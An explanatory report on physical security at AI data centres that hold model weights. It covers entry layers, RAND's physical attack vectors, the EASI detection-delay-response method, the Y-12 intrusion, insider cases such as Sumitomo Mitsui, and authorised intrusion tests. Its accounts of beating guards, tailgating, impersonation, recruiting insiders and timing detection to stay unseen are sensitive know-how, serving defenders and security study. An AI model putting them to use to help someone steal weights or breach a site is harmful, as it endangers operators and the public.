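# Physical access control at AI data centres and how attackers get past it

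## What an AI data centre protects and how entry is controlled

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of the specialised computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It resembles other large data centres in most respects, but its machines hold the trained models, and an intruder who reaches the right machine may be able to copy a model without removing anything. Physical access control is the practice of deciding who can get near these machines. It includes fences and guards as well as the physical access control system, which consists of the badges, readers, controllers, locks, software and procedures that determine who may pass through a door.

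Hacking rightly gets most of the attention in AI security, but physical intrusion is less rare than it may sound. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a collection of more than 20,000 data breaches reported in the United States, almost 12 per cent of which involved some physical element. That figure covers breaches in general rather than those at AI companies, and RAND notes that the source may define "physical" differently than RAND does.

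### Model weights and their copies

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer starts with an architecture, a fixed structure of mathematical operations with adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers using an enormous body of data. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding research.

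Someone who steals the weights skips all of that and, according to RAND, needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because many engineers have to know it and any of them can leave with it memorised. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights. With both the architecture and the computing power, the thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

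One copy is therefore enough. The theft leaves the original in place, so nobody finds a gap on a shelf, and the owner has no way of calling the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. (Where a developer has published a model's weights on purpose, guarding particular copies of them no longer makes sense.)

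An AI data centre has many copies of a model's weights to guard. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the computing side of a centre into computing, data storage, access and management zones. The weights are mainly in the first two. During training, they are held in fast memory packaged with the accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. The training job also saves frequent checkpoints so that it can resume after hardware failures, which at this scale happen daily and sometimes hourly. A checkpoint from late in the run is close to a finished model. Once the model is in service, inference servers load the weights onto accelerators to produce output, so a popular model occupies many machines at once. Storage systems and backups hold further copies.

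Some copies of a model's weights leave the developer's premises. RAND lists five environments where a developer must protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), for example, runs OpenAI's o3 model on its supercomputer Venado, over a classified network. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox story that van der Weij excerpted on the forum LessWrong, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases.

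Couriers can carry a model into a building in briefcases, and a thief can carry one out the same way. This weakens the common argument that weights are too big to steal. RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes and says their size helps the defender, because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. That is plausible for copying over a network, but size is much less of an obstacle to someone inside the building.

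RAND treats keeping all copies of the model weights on a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections. A vault at the main site does little to protect the weights if a forgotten backup sits in an ordinary server room.

### Copying, planting, destroying

What an attacker has to do inside, and for how long, depends on the purpose of the visit. Three aims recur.

RAND's report addresses attackers who aim to copy the weights. They must reach a machine or drive that holds the weights, deal with any encryption, and carry or send terabytes out. If the theft succeeds, the site keeps running as before, which helps an attacker who wants to keep it secret from the owner.

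Planting something for later use takes far less time on site. RAND describes intruders who leave behind a device or software that captures a password or key when an authorised employee next logs in, or that extracts data at that moment. RAND concludes that encryption alone does not keep out an attacker with physical access, because the intruder need not read anything during the visit. The attack can still succeed even if guards catch the intruder empty-handed and escort him off the site.

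An attacker may want to destroy or seize the site without wanting the weights. Guo and Tomlinson mention attacks on power and cooling as one way of denying service, and a stand-off attack, such as a drone strike, causes damage without anyone entering the building. Seizure can also help with theft, because an armed force that holds the building not only denies it to the owner but has time to work on the machines, which a burglar lacks.

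Protecting against one of these aims can weaken protection against another. Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security*, a public page about its data centres, describes how the company splits data into chunks and replicates them across many computers in different locations, so that no single failure loses them. This helps protect data against fire or a missile, but replicating model weights conflicts with RAND's advice to keep copies few and central, because each replica also has to be guarded. A developer worried about both theft and destruction has to compromise on the number of copies.

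### From the fence to the rack

Large operators publish very similar outlines of their physical security, all based on defence in depth. *Data Center Security Principles*, a 2026 guide from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, describes this as successive layers that compensate for one another, so that an intruder who defeats one still faces the next. The operators' outlines cover cloud data centres in general and are written partly to reassure customers, so they are good evidence of which layers exist but weak evidence of how well those layers work.

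The outermost layer is the perimeter. Google puts signs and fencing at the property boundary, so anyone who goes further in has no innocent reason to be there. Behind these, it has an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, overlapping thermal cameras and guard patrols at all hours. These measures are meant to slow anyone approaching, make them easy to see, and keep vehicles from reaching the building.

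People who reach the lobby must prove who they are. Microsoft staffs its entrances with security officers and requires two-factor authentication with biometrics, meaning two kinds of proof, one of them bodily. It approves access to a particular part of the building for a set period, and people may not stay longer. Goods have a separate entrance, which needs comparable care. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) describes a loading dock that Google keeps physically isolated from the rest of the data centre. Trucks need prior approval, and a guard must be present whenever a shipment comes or goes.

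The next control is the single-person portal, a tubular doorway that Google calls a circle lock. It has room for only one person at a time, whereas an ordinary door stays open long enough for a second person to follow the first, who often holds it out of politeness. The version Wong walked through checks the badge and scans the eyes before the far side opens.

The data hall, which holds the machines, lies beyond these checks. At Microsoft, entry to the hall requires prior approval and a full-body metal detection screening. Unlike the earlier checks, the screening is meant to find things that a known and approved person might bring in or take out, such as a storage drive.

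In a building that several companies share, each tenant's racks usually stand inside a cage, a mesh enclosure within the hall. The cage matters to any AI developer that rents space, because other tenants' technicians are also allowed in the hall. The last barrier is the locked rack, which Microsoft includes among its standard measures. The lock keeps people who are allowed in the hall to the machines they came to work on, but the rack door is thin and isn't relied on to stop a determined intruder.

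Data centres also have to control what leaves the building. RAND says discarded storage devices give attackers an easy, low-risk opportunity. Wong reports that Google tracks each hard drive by barcode from acquisition to destruction and overwrites failed drives with zeros. Drives that staff cannot erase go into secure storage until someone physically destroys them. Google counts the room where this happens as the sixth and innermost of its security layers, deeper than the data hall.

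These barriers have to let many people through. Google describes its data centres as industrial complexes that need a wide range of roles and skills to run. At an AI site, frequent hardware failures presumably bring in more technicians with more spare parts. Operators usually apply least privilege, giving each person only the minimum access that the job requires. At Google, for example, permission to enter the second security layer does not give access to the third. The Security Industry Association pairs this with a principle of "proportionate security friction", acknowledging that controls can also impede the work they protect. Staff under pressure to restore a failed cluster will be tempted to work around a door that delays them ten minutes each time.

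### What happens when someone presents a badge

A credential is what a person presents to get through a door, such as a badge, PIN or fingerprint. When a technician holds a badge to the reader beside the door, the reader takes an identifying number from the badge's chip or, in stronger designs, a cryptographic proof that the badge is genuine. The reader then passes the result on, and in a typical installation it does not determine whether the door unlocks.

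The controller, usually a circuit board in a locked cabinet on the protected side of the door, checks the number against the permission database, which lists who may open which doors and at what hours. Administrators maintain the master list centrally, and controllers commonly keep a local copy so that doors still work when the network fails. If the badge is permitted at that door at that time, and any second factor matches, the controller releases the lock for a few seconds. A sensor on the frame detects whether the door opened and whether it closed again. The log records the badge, door, time and outcome, including refusals.

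According to Wong, every access point at Google's data centres has a reader that checks permissions, a sensor alerts security staff when a door stays open too long, and each door or gate must close before the next person or vehicle can badge in.

A badge reader identifies the badge but not the person carrying it, so a borrowed badge will still open the door. Sensitive doors therefore add an iris scan or a fingerprint. The permission database is another weakness. If a manager forgets to remove a contractor whose job has ended, the system will keep admitting that contractor for as long as the record remains. An attacker who can alter the database doesn't need to forge a badge. Some badges and readers also have technical flaws.

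Guards and cameras cover what the electronic access controls miss. A guard can ask a man wheeling a server towards the exit for his work order, which a lock can't do. When a door alarm sounds, staff in the security operations centre, the room from which they watch the whole site, can check the door on camera and judge whether the cause is an intruder or something harmless, such as a trolley left in the doorway. Google adds thermal cameras so that the picture is as clear at night as by day. The access log doesn't stop anyone and is useful only if someone reads it, which is why the trade body insists on monitoring as well as recording. When an alarm turns out to be real, guards are still needed to go and confront the intruder.

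### RAND's seven physical attack vectors

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way of getting closer to the weights, from published literature and interviews with 32 experts. It kept a vector if it found evidence of successful use in the real world, if several experts testified to cases that never became public, or if most of those who commented thought the method new but likely. Seven of the 38 make up the category of unauthorised physical access:

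- Direct physical access to sensitive systems: someone reaches a server or similar device by breaking in, by impersonating an employee or client, or through a real job such as cleaning or maintenance.
- Malicious placement of portable devices: the attacker leaves a USB stick, a cable or another small device where an employee is likely to plug it in.
- Physical access to devices in other locations: the target is a laptop or phone at an employee's home, in a hotel room or at an airport.
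- Evasion of physical access control systems: the attacker compromises or disables the digital locks, cameras and alarms on which the site relies.
- Penetration of physical hardware security: having reached a protected device, the attacker overcomes the defences built into the hardware itself.
- Armed break-in: trained intruders enter, covertly or openly, and use violence if they need to.
- Military takeover: a state, or an exceptionally large criminal organisation, captures the facility by force.

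This list organises the sections on methods of attack that follow. Its entries overlap, since a false cleaner may also carry a USB stick. They also differ greatly in who could attempt them. RAND's experts largely agreed about who could carry out conventional digital attacks, but gave widely varying answers on physical access. They disagreed more about the most capable attackers than about the rest.

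RAND's scheme lists bribery, extortion and placing a recruit inside the company separately, under human intelligence, although a bribed technician can reach the same machines as a burglar and has a valid badge. The scheme omits stand-off attacks because RAND considered only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights.

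## How detection, delay and response decide whether an intruder is stopped

A locked door only delays an intruder who has time and the right tools, and the delay is useful only if someone arrives before he has finished. In the 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a way to calculate the chance of someone arriving in time at a nuclear site. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, presented a version that ran on a hand-held calculator. *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Garcia, 2001) explains the method to security students and facilities managers. The American military's guide to electronic security systems, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), uses the same three headings of detect, delay and respond. The detailed examples come from nuclear sites, so anyone applying the method to an AI data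 centre has to measure that building's own times and probabilities.

The method gives no credit for deterrence. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) summarises Garcia's view that deterrence has little value in protecting an asset. *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) explains that Sandia leaves deterrence out because it is nearly impossible to measure, and that a lack of past attacks on a site does not prove that its defences deterred anyone.

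### What counts as detection, delay and response

Whitehead and colleagues describe detection as a chain in which a sensor reacts, the alarm reaches a screen, and a person investigates it and judges it to be real. If that person dismisses the alarm, no detection has occurred. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 guidance, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, accordingly defines the probability of detection as the probability of sensing multiplied by the probability of correct assessment. If a fence sensor registers nine in ten climbers but operators dismiss half of those alarms, the probability of detection is only 0.45.

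Operators dismiss alarms because most of them are harmless. Animals and weather trigger outdoor sensors, and one remedy is to sound the alarm only when two different kinds of sensor react within a short interval. If the sensors' nuisance alarms are unrelated, Whitehead and colleagues calculate the hourly rate of joint nuisance alarms by multiplying the two sensors' hourly rates together, then multiplying by the interval as a fraction of an hour. Two sensors that each produce one nuisance alarm an hour, paired over a one-minute interval, produce one joint alarm about every 60 hours. However, both sensors now have to detect a real intruder. If each does so nine times in ten, and independently, the pair does so about eight times in ten.

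Delay is the time that barriers add to an intruder's progress after detection. If an intruder spends an hour getting through a thick outer wall and the first sensor is behind it, that hour doesn't count as delay, because nobody is on the way yet. The method therefore favours sensors far from the target and strong barriers close to it.

Response consists of interruption, in which enough responders reach the right place to stop the intruder's progress, and neutralisation, in which they defeat him by capturing him, killing him or making him give up and flee. The response time covers passing on the alarm, collecting equipment and travelling. For an imaginary vault, Whitehead and colleagues assume that two guards are already at the entrance, a special response team arrives in 180 seconds and the local police arrive in 30 minutes. If a data centre's guards have orders only to watch and telephone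 the police, the calculation should use the police response time. With the vault's figures, the barriers would then have to hold for 30 minutes instead of three.

### The critical detection point

An intruder can smash through each barrier, accepting that alarms will sound and hoping to finish before anyone comes, or take as long as needed to avoid the sensors. A site that adds up only its delays, or only its chances of detection, has prepared for only one of these tactics. The worst case for the defender is an intruder who avoids detection for as long as an alarm could still bring responders in time, then moves as fast as possible.

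The critical detection point is the last point on an intruder's route at which the remaining delay still exceeds the response time. The intruder should avoid detection until that point and then move as fast as possible, because any later alarm comes too late for responders to interrupt him. The probability of interruption is the chance that the site detects him at or before that point.

In a hypothetical example, an intruder is heading for a rack in a data hall. The fence, the building door and the data-hall door have sensors, and a cage surrounds the racks. Responders take 200 seconds to arrive after an alarm.

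| Sensor | Probability of detection | Delay remaining | Delay remaining with a stronger cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 300 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Building door | 0.8 | 180 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Data-hall door | 0.9 | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |

With the original cage, only an alarm at the fence leaves more than 200 seconds to respond, so the probability of interruption is 0.5. The probability that at least one sensor detects the intruder is higher, at 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.99, because it includes alarms that come too late for staff to interrupt the intrusion.

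Suppose the operator strengthens the cage so that it takes 60 seconds longer to get through. An alarm at the building door then leaves 240 seconds, which is enough. The fence detects half of intruders and the building door detects 80 per cent of the rest, so the probability of interruption becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

A stronger data-hall door that delayed the intruder by the same extra minute would have worked as well as the stronger cage, but an extra minute of delay anywhere before the building door would not have helped. Delay outside the fence comes before any detection. Delay between the fence and the building door lengthens only the time that follows a fence alarm, which was already sufficient. A perfect sensor on the data-hall door would not help either, but responders arriving 30 seconds sooner would help exactly as much as the stronger cage. The choice between barriers and guards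 therefore depends partly on cost. Whitehead and colleagues calculate that a nuclear plant needing ten fewer guards on each shift would save $210 million over 40 years, before paying for the barriers that replaced them.

A real building offers an intruder many routes, and an analyst has to score each one because the site is only as secure as its lowest-scoring route. Whitehead and colleagues draw a site as a series of nested areas and list every way of crossing from one to the next, including doors, walls, ducts and roofs. The drawing can expose shortcuts, such as a wall that a sensitive room shares with an outer area, which lets an intruder skip a layer. It also shows where money is wasted, such as on a thick concrete wall with a flimsy fire door, or on a vault door in a wall that hand tools can breach in seconds.

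Interruption is not yet success, since the responders may lose. The effectiveness of the whole system is the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability of neutralisation. Sandia has no standard way of calculating the latter. Whitehead and colleagues illustrate it with coin tosses: a guard and an intruder shoot at each other, each with an even chance of hitting, until at least one of them is dead. The guard's side wins two times in three, but only because the authors count it as a win when both die. With that figure, the improved data centre's 0.9 falls to 0.6. (All of these are chances of success once an attack has begun. How often attacks will come is a separate question, and a much harder one.)

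### When the times are uncertain

In the example above, the guards always arrive too late, because the delay is 180 seconds and the response takes 200. In practice both times vary, since some intruders fumble with a lock and some guards are already near the right door. The full EASI model therefore takes an average time and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) for each of the intruder's tasks and for the response.

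*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) sets out the calculation. For each sensor, the user multiplies the probability of detection by the probability that the message reaches the responders, which gives the probability of an alarm, A. The user then subtracts the average response time from the average delay remaining to get the responders' margin. To find the standard deviation of that margin, the user squares the standard deviations of the remaining tasks and of the response, adds them and takes the square root.

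If the times follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the margin divided by its spread determines R, the chance that the responders arrive first. A margin of zero gives R = 0.5, and a margin of twice the spread gives about 0.98. The last step adds up the sensors, counting each one only for the intruders whom all the earlier ones missed:

P(interruption) = A₁R₁ + (1 − A₁)A₂R₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)A₃R₃ + …

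Suppose every message in the invented data centre gets through and the spread of each margin is 50 seconds. With the original cage, the probability of interruption rises from 0.5 to about 0.63, because responders sometimes arrive in time after an alarm at the building door. With the stronger cage, it drops from 0.9 to about 0.82, because they sometimes arrive too late after the same alarm. The simple version exaggerates the benefit of the stronger cage because it treats interruption as certain even when the delay barely exceeds the response time.

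In Bennett and Sasser's example, a saboteur crosses a fence and an open yard, then breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component. A camera covering the yard detects him with a probability of 0.3, and the sensors on the two doors each do so with a probability of 0.97. Responders take four minutes on average, and nine messages in ten get through. The probability of interruption is only 0.35, because the door sensors react too late. The outer door's sensor reacts once he is through the door, when he needs another 3.6 minutes, so the responders usually arrive just too late. When the inner door's sensor reacts, he has six seconds of work left. With the same door sensors, increasing the camera's probability of detection to 0.8 raises the probability of interruption to 0.75, and halving the response time instead raises it to 0.91.

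The spread in this model covers how much times vary from one attempt to the next, but not uncertainty about the averages, which is likely to be the bigger problem at a building nobody has tested. If the true detection probability of the building door's sensor could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the simple calculation with the stronger cage gives a probability of interruption between 0.8 and 0.95. Researchers at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) have worked on a version of the probability of interruption that makes its uncertainty explicit. The method is probably safest for comparing two designs for the same building, because errors in the shared assumptions affect both.

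### Stopping an act and catching a thief on the way out

The time available to stop an intruder ends when he achieves his aim, so the same building can be strong against one aim and weak against another. A saboteur only has to damage his target, but a thief who has to carry something away must also get out, which adds delay and perhaps another search. For this reason, Whitehead and colleagues regard sabotage as harder to defend against at nuclear power plants.

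If a thief at the invented data centre with its original cage needs 150 seconds to get a storage drive off the site after reaching it, the delays remaining after the three alarms grow to 450, 330 and 210 seconds. All three exceed 200 seconds, so the probability of interruption rises to 0.99, provided that the guards can reach him just as quickly on his way out. The probability is still 0.5 against someone who wants to wreck the same rack, or to plant a device in it and does not mind being caught afterwards.

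Bennett and Sasser's theft example gives a probability of interruption of 0.91, compared with 0.35 for their saboteur. The thief also has to get out, but most of the difference comes from the inner door, which takes five minutes to get through in the theft example instead of three. With that longer delay, an alarm at the outer door would leave the responders enough time even if the thief had only to reach the material.

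The chance to catch a thief on his way out helps the defender less when the target is model weights. That chance remains if the thief must carry out a drive, but if he can send the weights over a network, the theft is complete when the transfer ends, and searching him at the exit is too late. Copying terabytes takes time, which counts as delay if an alarm has already sounded. But if the thief escapes, a data centre is worse off than a nuclear plant, because the police may recover stolen uranium days later but can't be sure of recovering every copy of the weights.

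Nuclear sites also have a second chance to notice a theft, because they count their material. Sicherman's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* describes a model of how likely periodic checks such as inventories are to reveal that an insider has taken material. A data centre can also count its drives, but the count will not reveal copying. Late detection is more useful against a planted device. If staff learn of the intrusion before anyone logs in, they can take the affected machines out of service, although they must first work out which ones are affected.

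### The intrusion at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons, and in 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security. In the early hours of 28 July that year, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the outside of the uranium storage building and defaced it. The US Department of Energy's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found in its *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) that they had cut through three fences before any guard saw them.

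The sensors worked, and staff knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, which policy did not allow for this purpose. The camera showed the protesters cutting their way in, but he did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the window beside him. When the protesters started beating on the wall with a hammer, officers mistook the noise for maintenance work.

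The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* that a single guard arrived 20 minutes later, and that staff had ignored the alarms because false ones were routine and the cameras were broken. At least one officer did check, so "ignored" is slightly too strong. But no one assessed the alarms correctly, so under the model there was no detection, however good the sensors were.

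Equipment failures made assessment harder. A fixed camera covering where the intruders came through had been out of service for about six months, and Y-12 had classed its cameras as equipment whose repair could wait. Another security feature, which the DOE Office of Inspector General does not identify, would probably have exposed the intruders as soon as they entered the fenced zone. It was not working either, and nobody knew for how long, because routine tests checked only that the device was sending a signal.

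The site had also left out a delay barrier that it used elsewhere in its protected area. Officials disagreed about whether this was to save money or because the building was strong enough without it. The inspectors thought the barrier might have slowed or even prevented the intrusion. By Sandia's reasoning, though, it would have helped little that night, because delay is useful only when responders are on their way.

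Even when a guard arrived, he did not respond effectively. He told the inspectors that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered. He did not secure the area, and he let them fetch things from their backpacks until a supervisor took over.

A review in May 2012 had reported a high probability of detecting intruders at Y-12. The inspectors did not dispute this, but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarm system. One contractor managed the equipment and another employed the guards. Managers received a daily list of broken devices, but nobody worked out their combined effect. A developer that rents part of a data centre could easily end up in a similar position, with the landlord watching the outer doors and the developer responsible for the cage.

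The intrusion is strong evidence that people had placed too much confidence in the detection figures used in the model. It also supports the rule that an alarm doesn't count as a detection until it has been assessed. A single intrusion cannot prove a probability wrong, because even a site with a score of 0.9 fails one time in ten. The protesters also didn't try to steal uranium, so the case doesn't show that they could have.

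The figures for guards are also suspect. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's guard test in a patrol vehicle. A 2004 inquiry had concluded that two guards saw computer simulations of the scenarios before a performance test. A probability of neutralisation estimated from such tests would partly reflect the guards' advance knowledge of the test.

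### Insiders, deception and shared failures

The basic calculation describes an outsider who has to cross every layer, but Whitehead and colleagues acknowledge that an insider may start at any point on the route. An authorised technician in the invented data centre starts inside the hall without having set off an alarm, so the probability of interruption is zero unless something in the hall detects what he does. A second person can provide that detection under a two-person rule, but Whitehead and colleagues add that this person must have a reliable way to raise the alarm. The IAEA recommends analysing insiders separately, combining the study of routes with specific scenarios, including ones where an insider helps an outsider.

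Deception removes delay as well as detection, because a guard who believes a false story opens the door himself. Bennett and Sasser mention false credentials as an option for their saboteur, but assume in their example that he sneaks in.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. In the data centre with the stronger cage, the figure of 0.9 assumes that if the fence fails to produce an alarm, the building door still has an 80 per cent chance of producing one. That is reasonable if the cause was a blind spot at the fence, but not if it was an operator who had stopped believing alarms or a fault in the computer that displays them, because either would defeat the door sensor too. If there is a 20 per cent chance that such a fault has disabled the whole alarm room, the probability of interruption falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and adding more sensors to the same system cannot raise it above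 0.8.

Attackers can deliberately cause a shared failure. Gordon and Wyss (2005), also at Sandia, compared two methods for assessing physical and computer security together, because sites increasingly relied on computers to run their physical defences. The IAEA calls a coordinated cyber and physical attack a "blended attack", and recommends that evaluators simulate cases where the alarm station receives false data without anyone noticing. A site can fail this test even if all its sensors pass their individual tests.

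## Entry by deception, insiders and devices outside the site

An intruder whom the staff let in is not delayed and sets off no alarm. The readers, controllers and locks work as designed, and the access log may record only an ordinary entry. Deception works because the equipment cannot check whether only one person went through the door, whether a visitor is who he claims to be, or whether someone with a real job inside will do only that job. According to RAND, an attacker can often get directly to the servers in one of these ways if the company doesn't have exceptional security practices.

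### Following and impersonating authorised people

Tailgating, or following an authorised person through a door, lets more than one person enter on a single valid badge. A single-person portal prevents this, but only where people have to use it. Server racks and pallets don't fit through a tubular doorway, so a data centre also needs wide doors, where a guard has to count the people entering. Exit badge readers also help detect tailgating. If someone badges out of a hall but the log has no record of them entering, they probably followed somebody else in.

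An impersonator relies on guards and receptionists accepting a uniform, a company name or a confident manner as proof that someone may enter. Sites can instead require a verified work order, which the operator's own staff write before the visit and which lists the technician's name, the machine and the hours. The guard should confirm it with whoever ordered the work, using contact details the site already holds, because an impersonator could supply a false telephone number.

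A work order shows only that a job exists. An escort is supposed to make sure the visitor sticks to it, which takes some technical knowledge. A guard who can't tell a replacement part from an additional one can confirm only which rack the visitor stood at. Escorts are also expensive, so an operator with many repairs to do will be tempted to have one escort watch three technicians in different aisles.

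### Cleaners, technicians and other insiders

A genuine cleaner or technician passes every check of identity and permission. These checks work only if people allowed into a room do only what they came to do. According to RAND, an insider's job need not involve the sensitive machines, as long as it brings them into the right room. For example, a mechanic reportedly carried malicious software into Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

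A site can restore part of that assumption by limiting the access people could misuse. Cleaners, for example, can work in the data hall at set hours with an escort. The two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a sensitive system, goes further because an insider has to deceive or recruit a colleague. If one employee in a hundred were corrupt and managers paired people at random, both members of a pair would be corrupt about once in 10,000 pairings. That figure doesn't apply if the insider can choose his partner, or if one recruiter has approached the whole shift. Someone outside the pair should therefore assign partners.

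Vetting checks a person's past, but an employee may be recruited after being hired. RAND describes recruiters who hide whom they work for and tailor their story to the employee's beliefs, so an employee can help a foreign state while thinking he is helping a good cause. Other recruiters pay or threaten employees, or draw them into a small offence and then blackmail them with it. The most capable attackers can also train people before they apply for the job. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, even though US intelligence agencies presumably vet their staff more strictly than cleaning contractors do. Vetting can still exclude some unsuitable applicants, but it has to continue after hiring, and employees need a way to report a recruitment attempt without ending their careers.

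The insider's part in an attack can be small. Finextra's *Barclays employee accused of acting as inside man for £1.25m cyber-heist* reports allegations in a London court that a bank employee helped a gang connect a remote-control device to a computer at his branch. The gang then allegedly used his login to make 128 transfers from six business accounts.

### The Sumitomo Mitsui case

In 2004 a gang tried to steal £229 million through the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank. According to RAND, the attackers posed as overnight janitors and installed keyloggers, which record what people type. Early press coverage was similar, but iTnews' *How to clean up after Sumitomo Mitsui* says a report that cleaners had fitted keylogging hardware had been officially denied.

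The accounts from around the 2009 trial are better evidence because they draw on the prosecution's case and on Marc Kirby, the detective who led the investigation. According to The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009), a security supervisor at the bank smuggled in two hackers, who used commercial keylogging software instead of special hardware. All three men admitted conspiracy to steal.

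The hackers first entered in September 2004 and installed the software on several computers. According to iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist*, the program saved keystrokes and screenshots in a file on each machine. Because it sent nothing out through the firewall, the bank's security systems did not detect it. A few weeks later the supervisor let the hackers in again, and they collected the passwords and started making transfers. Hughes (2009) reports in *Gang 'tried to steal £229m from bank'* that the prosecution counted ten attempts on the first night and eleven the next day.

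Every transfer failed because of mistakes in what the hackers typed, according to all the accounts, though they differ over the details. On their way out, the hackers cut network cables to slow the investigation. Staff found the damage when they returned after the weekend.

The supervisor had also turned down the sensitivity of the motion-activated cameras so that most of them recorded nothing, but he missed two or three, and those showed him coming in with two strangers. A colleague had already asked him why he was letting people in at night. He answered that they had come to play poker, which would have been a reason to report him even if it had been true.

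One man controlled the entrance and the cameras, and colleagues also went to him about anything odd. Splitting his powers would have helped more than a single-person portal or a criminal record check. If changing a camera's settings had required a second person's approval, he would have needed an accomplice, and if it had raised an alert in another office, someone there could have noticed. A portal would not have stopped him, since he could presumably have sent the hackers through it one at a time, and a record check would not have stopped him because he had no known record. iTnews reports that the gang recruited him after people heard him bragging in pubs about his role at the bank.

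The bank later linked its physical and electronic access systems and required one-time passwords and fingerprints for every login. Linked systems can refuse a login at a desk when the employee has not badged into the building. One-time passwords prevent an attacker from reusing a recorded password the next day, but malicious software can still act while the employee is logged in.

Sumitomo's payments also required confirmation, a protection that model weights lack by default. After the hackers left, the bank received a request to confirm the transfer, and nobody did. An attacker can copy weights without any such confirmation unless the developer has built a system that requires a second person to approve every export.

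### What authorised tests have found

Tests in which people try to get past an organisation's defences give a rough idea of how often deception works. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, researcher Trajce Dimkov lent laptops to 30 randomly chosen staff and asked students to steal them. *Stealing for science* (2012) reports 60 attempts, of which 30 succeeded. Dimkov had asked the staff to chain the laptops to their desks and lock their doors, but some forgot, and in other cases a cleaner or caretaker opened the door for a student with a convincing story. If no laptop was stolen twice, the students eventually got all 30, so the 50% success rate per attempt understates the danger from a thief who can try again.

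Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2010), in *Laptop theft*, combined tests like these with records of real thefts at two universities. They concluded that cameras and access control played a limited role and that staff awareness mattered most. That conclusion fits buildings that hundreds of outsiders enter every day. A data centre has far fewer strangers and far more locked doors, so access controls should matter more there.

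*The persuasion and security awareness experiment* measured how much training helps in a randomised trial. In it, 31 people posing as strangers visited 118 employees and asked for their office keys. Of the employees who had received no warning, 62.5 per cent handed over their keys, compared with 37.0 per cent of those who had been warned. Claiming authority made no significant difference. An intruder can still ask more than one person. If he asks three trained employees, each with a 37 per cent chance of complying, and nobody reports him, the chance that at least one hands over a key is 75 per cent. An employee who refuses and then raises the alarm therefore protects colleagues too.

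People are bad at predicting how they will behave in this situation, so a staff survey is no substitute for a test. University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) reports that 97 per cent of employees had said they would never give a stranger their key, yet 59 per cent of those asked did so. (This may overlap with the experiment on 118 employees.) All of them had also said they would never install software for a stranger, but 40 per cent of the 162 employees the researcher telephoned did.

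The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested guards as well as office workers. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) describes 27 attempts to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into 14 federal buildings. Guards found the item 14 times. In 488 of the guard service's own tests, guards missed about half of the items. The service attributed most failures to a "human factor", but GAO found that some of these failures involved faulty equipment or a botched second search.

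GAO also tested whether people could enter areas closed to the public. Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026) reports that GAO investigators got into such areas, including offices and a blood-draw laboratory, at 8 of 16 Department of Veterans Affairs medical facilities. GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) adds that investigators carried a prohibited knife into all 30 facilities where they tried. Only two of the 30 had metal detectors, and one of those was out of use. The other sounded, but nobody questioned the investigator, so no detection took place by Sandia's definition.

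None of these tests took place at a data centre, and the choice of sites limits what they show even about similar buildings. GAO picked its sites for variety rather than at random, and says that its results do not generalise. It also aimed the veterans' hospital tests at weaknesses the department had already identified, which should raise the failure rate. The samples are also small, so even if the 16 facilities had been chosen at random, 8 successes would fit a true rate anywhere between about 28 and 72 per cent.

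Tests can also overstate the threat, because an authorised tester doesn't risk prison and may be bolder than a real intruder. They can understate it too, because a state that wants model weights can prepare for months, which a university or an auditor usually can't. No one should therefore use "50 per cent" in a calculation for an AI data centre, or assume that guards and trained staff stop nearly everyone. An operator can learn more by testing its own site without warning the guards on duty, and by counting the attempts they stopped and reported as well as the successful entries.

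### Sites still under construction

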